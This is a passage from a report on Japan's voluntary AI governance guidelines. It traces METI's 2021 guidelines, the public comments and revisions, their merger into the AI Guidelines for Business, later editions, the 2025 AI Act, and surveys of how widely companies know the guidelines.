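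When it announced a toolkit for assessing AI ethics, Fujitsu argued more broadly that designers and developers can interpret guidelines written in ordinary language differently, and that it is hard to judge whether anyone has reviewed them properly. In the lending example, for instance, two lenders could both answer "yes" to every question under 2-2 C and still reach opposite conclusions about the same system, because one measures the difference between approval rates and the other measures their ratio.

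METI had a better answer when a commenter asked for an example of an industry-standard gap analysis. It pointed to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which METI had helped write. Those guidelines addressed a similar problem, because Japan's existing cross-sector guidelines on AI quality did not specifically consider oil and chemical plants. One plant owner said that it could not entrust important equipment to AI without a better assessment of reliability, and that unimportant equipment might not need inspecting at all.

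Under the plant-safety guideline, an owner first states what the whole system must achieve, then chooses one of four levels for avoiding risk and one of three for performance. These levels determine how strict the requirements are for the data, the model and its operation. In one worked case, where the AI looks for early signs of a fault, the chosen levels lead to the least strict requirements, under which the developer needs thorough data on normal operation but does not have to cover faults. Appendix 2 does not link the amount of work to the level of risk in this way. A developer should ensure it has "a sufficient amount of data", but has to decide what is sufficient.

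The sector guideline also saw some use. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), reports that the second edition came with seven completed records based on actual assessments. NITE (2022), a public testing body, proposed a way to evaluate AI safety technology that had not yet been tried on site, in which applicants would check their own systems with the guideline's record form.

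Lending is harder to standardise than plant safety. Plant owners, workers and neighbours all want to detect a fault before it causes an accident, even if they disagree about how many false alarms to tolerate. A lender and the people it refuses may disagree about what is fair, so a guideline for lenders would have to choose between measures of fairness or explain how to choose.

According to FSA's *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), Japan's Financial Services Agency has since issued a discussion paper for financial companies, in March 2025, and revised it in March 2026 after a forum with the industry. Two of the agency's staff, 山下 and 佐藤 (2026), write that the new version groups companies' methods of reducing risks to customers under four headings: design and testing before launch, explanations to customers, monitoring after launch, and the governance that supports all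 three.

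## Public comments, Ver. 1.1 and the merger into the AI Guidelines for Business, 2021 to 2026

The requests for examples came from a consultation that METI opened on 9 July 2021, the day it published the guidelines, and closed on 15 September. METI received twelve submissions from Japan and abroad and condensed them into 60 numbered comments. It published its replies on 28 January 2022, the date of the revised text, Ver. 1.1.

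### The dispute over incentives

The first commenter asked what a company gains by following guidelines without legal force and what it loses by ignoring them. The commenter warned that without an answer, perhaps nobody would consult them. METI had no answer yet but promised to keep looking into incentives. It repeated its expert group's conclusion that binding rules across all sectors were not appropriate for now, and added that managing the risks of AI is important in itself. It did not mention the group's idea of awarding extra points in government procurement.

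Comment 2 went further, predicting that non-binding guidelines would have little effect and pointing out that Japan had always managed fields such as medicine and transport through systems with some legal force. It said METI should therefore announce that parts of the guidelines might become binding, have a third party monitor companies, and certify them according to the results. At the least, METI could write that the guidelines were not legally binding "at present". METI replied that it did not rule out regulating particular sectors, but it did not respond to the proposals on monitoring and certification. It also did not add "at present" to the sentence on legal force in Ver. 1.1.

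Certification would also have partly answered the first commenter, since a company can show a certificate to its customers. But a certifier needs criteria that a company can pass or fail, and METI had declined to supply them even for a term such as "minor" harm.

Comment 5 supported METI's approach on the grounds that companies know more about their own risks than a regulator does, so they need flexibility rather than detailed rules that treat every industry alike. This is a good argument for letting companies choose the measures, but it does not answer comment 1, because a company can know its risks better than anyone and still have no reason to spend money on reducing them.

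Some commenters wanted METI to do more itself. One called for a nationwide, cross-company arrangement to provide the outside reviewers that gap analysis requires, arguing that it is inefficient for each company to find its own. METI answered that companies differ in their goals and organisation and should start individually. Another commenter wanted agile governance to become an international standard so that Japanese companies following it would not be isolated. METI pointed to a 2020 charter on cooperation in rule-making that Japan had adopted with six other countries, and left standardisation dependent on what industry wanted.

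### What changed in Ver. 1.1

METI's replies record these main changes:

- **Fair competition (3-3).** Companies should share operating problems "under the principle of fair competition". A commenter had worried that sharing information could lead to unfair conduct.
- **Outside opinions (5-2).** METI added NGOs and labour unions to the people a company might ask. It noted that the Global Partnership on AI, an international body to which Japan belongs, already treated both as important stakeholders.
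- **Roles.** Developers and operators now count as such only if they act "as a business". Two commenters had asked for finer categories that would recognise researchers and open-source communities. METI narrowed the existing definitions instead.
- **Goals (2-1).** A revised note makes clearer that a company should consider the benefits of AI as well as the harm when it sets goals.
- **Explainability.** METI added an explanation of what it means for an AI system to be explainable, using a proposal by the US standards agency NIST.

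METI also made smaller corrections. Under the revised 3-2, companies should "also" consider outside training materials, which makes clear that their own materials are sufficient. METI deleted a diagram on AI proficiency after a commenter pointed out that readers could take it to mean that more proficient companies stray further from the principles.

In this revision, METI changed a few words in three of the 21 targets, without adding or removing any targets. The reference to NGOs and unions is the change most likely to affect what a company does, but the company need only consider consulting them.

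### Why the ministries merged three guidelines

By 2023 companies had three sets of official guidance: METI's guidelines, MIC's 2017 draft on developing AI and MIC's 2019 guidelines on using it. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council published a preliminary paper on AI policy. The council wanted to promote AI but also saw a need for "guardrails", according to a METI official's slides (飯野, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, 2024). METI and MIC then combined and updated the three texts. They released a draft in December 2023, consulted on it from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April (MIC and METI, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要*, 2024).

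The ministries give their reasons in the introduction to a later edition, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025). Generative AI, which produces text, images or programs, had made AI available to many more people and brought new risks, such as infringement of intellectual property and the spread of false information. The ministries wanted a single guide to AI governance in place of the older three. METI's text was also becoming outdated, since it defined an AI system by its ability to make predictions, recommendations or decisions and did not mention generating content. The reasons for keeping the new guidelines voluntary were much the same as in 2021.

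The other influence was the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on generative AI that the G7 countries began after their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. In October the G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In December G7 ministers adopted a wider framework, which includes the code and twelve principles for everyone involved with AI. The Japanese ministries included these principles in the new guidelines. Since February 2025, developers of the most advanced systems have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the code, under a scheme run with the OECD.

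MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1"* (2025) shows where each part of the merged text came from. The Social Principles, adjusted to match foreign ones, supplied the basic philosophy. MIC's two guidelines went into ten "common guiding principles" and the chapters for each role. METI's guidelines provided the structure of the part on building AI governance, which takes up three of the main text's 39 pages.

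METI's guidelines arranged guidance by what a company does rather than by principle. The AI Guidelines for Business partly abandon that arrangement. In their main text, the longest part that applies to all companies again goes through the principles one by one, and METI's procedures are mostly in an appendix.

The draft drew far more attention than METI's guidelines had. The ministries counted 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals, many of them about copyright and illegal training data. Incentives also came up again, when one of a group of comments from three business associations asked the ministries to make clear what a company gains by following the guidelines. METI and MIC replied that they would bear it in mind for future revisions, which is no more than METI had offered in 2022.

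Another commenter had the opposite worry, that voluntary guidelines could burden conscientious Japanese companies but not their foreign competitors, because Japanese companies tend to treat official guidelines as obligatory in practice and foreign ones do not. The ministries gave the same reply.

### What became of the targets, the roles and the checklist

METI's action targets and fictional examples moved to Appendix 2 of the new guidelines, which MIC and METI describe as building on METI's Ver. 1.1. In the draft, MIC's *(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2024), the explanation of how to build AI governance fills about 40 pages. The main text covers much of the same ground more briefly, with some changes of substance:

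| METI's targets | Counterpart in the merged main text (March 2025 edition) |
|---|---|
| 1-1 to 1-3, 6-1 (analysis and repetition) | All remain. Companies should also take account of changes in outside conditions, such as regulation |
| 2-1 (goals) | Companies still only "consider" goals. These should fit the company's own purpose and vision, and can be built on the ten guiding principles |
| 3-1 (gap analysis) | The governance part mentions risk assessment and continuous monitoring, but not gap analysis |
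| 3-1-2 (informing users) | Providers explain foreseeable risks and remedies. Business users set up a contact point for those affected, within reason |
| 3-1-3 (data providers) | Gone as a task for data providers. Companies that receive the data are responsible for handling it |
| 3-2 (training) | Becomes part of a guiding principle on education and literacy |
| 3-3, 3-4-1 (sharing information and burdens) | Companies cooperate along the whole value chain and divide responsibility among themselves |
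| 3-4-2 (incident plans) | Companies work out a response and prepare to carry it out quickly |
| 4-1, 4-2 (records) | Companies keep logs, within reason, so that others can verify what a system did |
| 4-3 (disclosure) | Companies set a policy on AI governance or privacy and publish it |
| 5-1, 5-2 (evaluation) | Companies check that the AI management system works. The governance part does not mention independent reviewers |

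In two of its targets, METI had asked companies only to consider incident plans and disclosure, but the ministries now recommend both outright. Gap analysis, which was central to METI's system, is no longer prominent.

The roles changed more than the targets. A developer still builds AI systems. A provider puts them into a product or service for others, and a business user uses them in its work. The new definitions apply to the credit-scoring example as follows:

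| Party | Role under METI's guidelines | Role since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Developer | Developer |
| Bank | Operator | Provider to the car dealer, and business user when it relies on the scores for its own loans |
| Car dealer | User, with no targets | Business user, with a chapter of its own |
| Seller of repayment records | Data provider, with six targets | Outside the guidelines |
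| Loan applicant | None | Non-business user, outside the guidelines but owed certain treatment |

The AI Guidelines for Business are a clear improvement for the applicant. Under them, a business user that relies on AI output to evaluate someone should tell that person so, apply human judgement and give an explanation on request. METI's guidelines did not provide for such notice. One member of the public still objected to leaving people who may suffer losses outside the scope. The ministries answered that the guidelines were for businesses, but added a sentence promising to cover what businesses need to do for these people.

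The treatment of data providers is harder to defend. In the draft appendix, MIC explained that it would be extremely difficult to apply the guidelines to data sources that nobody can control. That reason holds for material collected from the open internet, but not for the seller of repayment records, which is a known company with a contract. For such cases the appendix refers both sides to separate guidelines on contracts. The software firm now has to negotiate for the description of the data that METI had asked the seller to supply. Mitsubishi Electric and others complained that the draft main text gave no reason for the exclusion. The ministries added the sentence placing responsibility on those who receive the data, and said they would keep considering whether to cover data providers in later editions.

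Several companies and associations, including Google and JDLA, also disliked the new set of roles because international discussions usually distinguish developers, deployers and users. Japan's "business user" includes many companies that others call deployers. The ministries did not change the roles.

The nine appendices of the AI Guidelines for Business do not include METI's list of 43 items for examining an AI system. The new checklist, Appendix 7, follows the ten guiding principles and has additional sheets for advanced AI systems and for AI governance. The chapters for developers and providers partly keep METI's order by stage of work. For example, they put the points about biased data under data preparation. Individual questions from METI's list may survive in those chapters or in the appendices, but no longer as a single list.

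### Later editions and the 2025 AI Act

The ministries have revised the merged guidelines several times. In the edition of 28 March 2025, also called Ver. 1.1, METI and MIC expanded the inherited appendix on governance. Companies had reported trouble adjusting their measures to the level of risk and finding qualified staff, so the ministries added a practical example on the first problem and advice on the second. They also described how the IT company NTT DATA, the start-up Ubie and the city of Kobe manage AI. In 2022 METI had refused requests for concrete examples so as not to favour particular fields.

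Ver. 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. According to the update plan that METI and MIC presented earlier that month, it covers AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, and "physical AI", which acts on the real world through machines. Companies should build in points where a person decides and give agents only the permissions they need.

The plan also moved discriminatory output from the list of technical risks to the list of ethical and legal ones, because technical properties alone do not determine whether an output is discriminatory. In the lending example, the same approval rates pass one fairness test and fail another. The appendix on governance stayed where it was, and Appendix 7 became a "checklist and worksheet", as MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) shows.

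Japan passed its first AI law between these two editions. The AI Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). Only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and the act contains no penalties. The AI Guidelines for Business therefore remain soft law, alongside a separate guideline that the government adopted under the act in December 2025. The commenter who submitted comment 2 had hoped that some of METI's guidelines would become legally binding, but the act did not make them so.

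The law firm nevertheless warns companies not to assume they can do nothing, because the two guidelines contain the practical standards that the act leaves out. In the draft of Ver. 1.2, MIC notes that the government's own rules for buying and using generative AI, adopted in May 2025, take the merged guidelines into account. Ver. 1.2 was still the latest edition in August 2026. In a July 2026 plan, the government promised to keep the whole system, including the act, under constant review.

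### Evidence of use

There is little evidence that companies used METI's own guidelines. The most concrete sign is comment 54, in which the commenter complained that auditing firms had begun selling assessments of AI proficiency while the consultation was still open. The commenter wanted METI to stop this, fearing that companies would receive inconsistent ratings while the text was unsettled. METI answered only that it was working to make the guidelines better known, and neither confirmed the claim nor objected to the practice. If the commenter was right, auditing firms saw a market in the guidelines within weeks, but the comment does not show how many companies bought an assessment or changed anything as a result.

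MIC's surveys since then have covered the merged guidelines. The first ran from 2 to 18 October 2024. MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) describes a web questionnaire for members of three associations, including JDLA, with a target of about 50 responses. In February 2025 MIC reported, apparently from this survey, that 79% of respondents knew of the guidelines, and attributed this to its publicity work.

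That figure probably overstates awareness among Japanese companies in general, because MIC chose associations with many members that develop, provide or use AI. Even there, about a fifth had not heard of the guidelines. With only 50 responses, sampling error alone could put the true figure for these associations anywhere from about 68% to 90%. Knowing of the guidelines also does not mean following them, a distinction MIC drew when it set out the survey's aims.

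MIC repeated the survey from 15 October to 7 November 2025, this time with five associations. One of the two new associations was the AI Governance Association, whose members are presumably more interested in the subject than most companies. The two surveys therefore don't reliably show a trend, since awareness could rise just because MIC asked a better-informed group.

The ministries' advisers also warned that the guidelines kept growing and that municipalities and small businesses just starting on AI governance needed something manageable. METI drafted a handbook for beginners, and MIC planned a chatbot to help readers find the relevant passages. In the summer of 2026, the lawyer Minoda (2026) described both as still under consideration.
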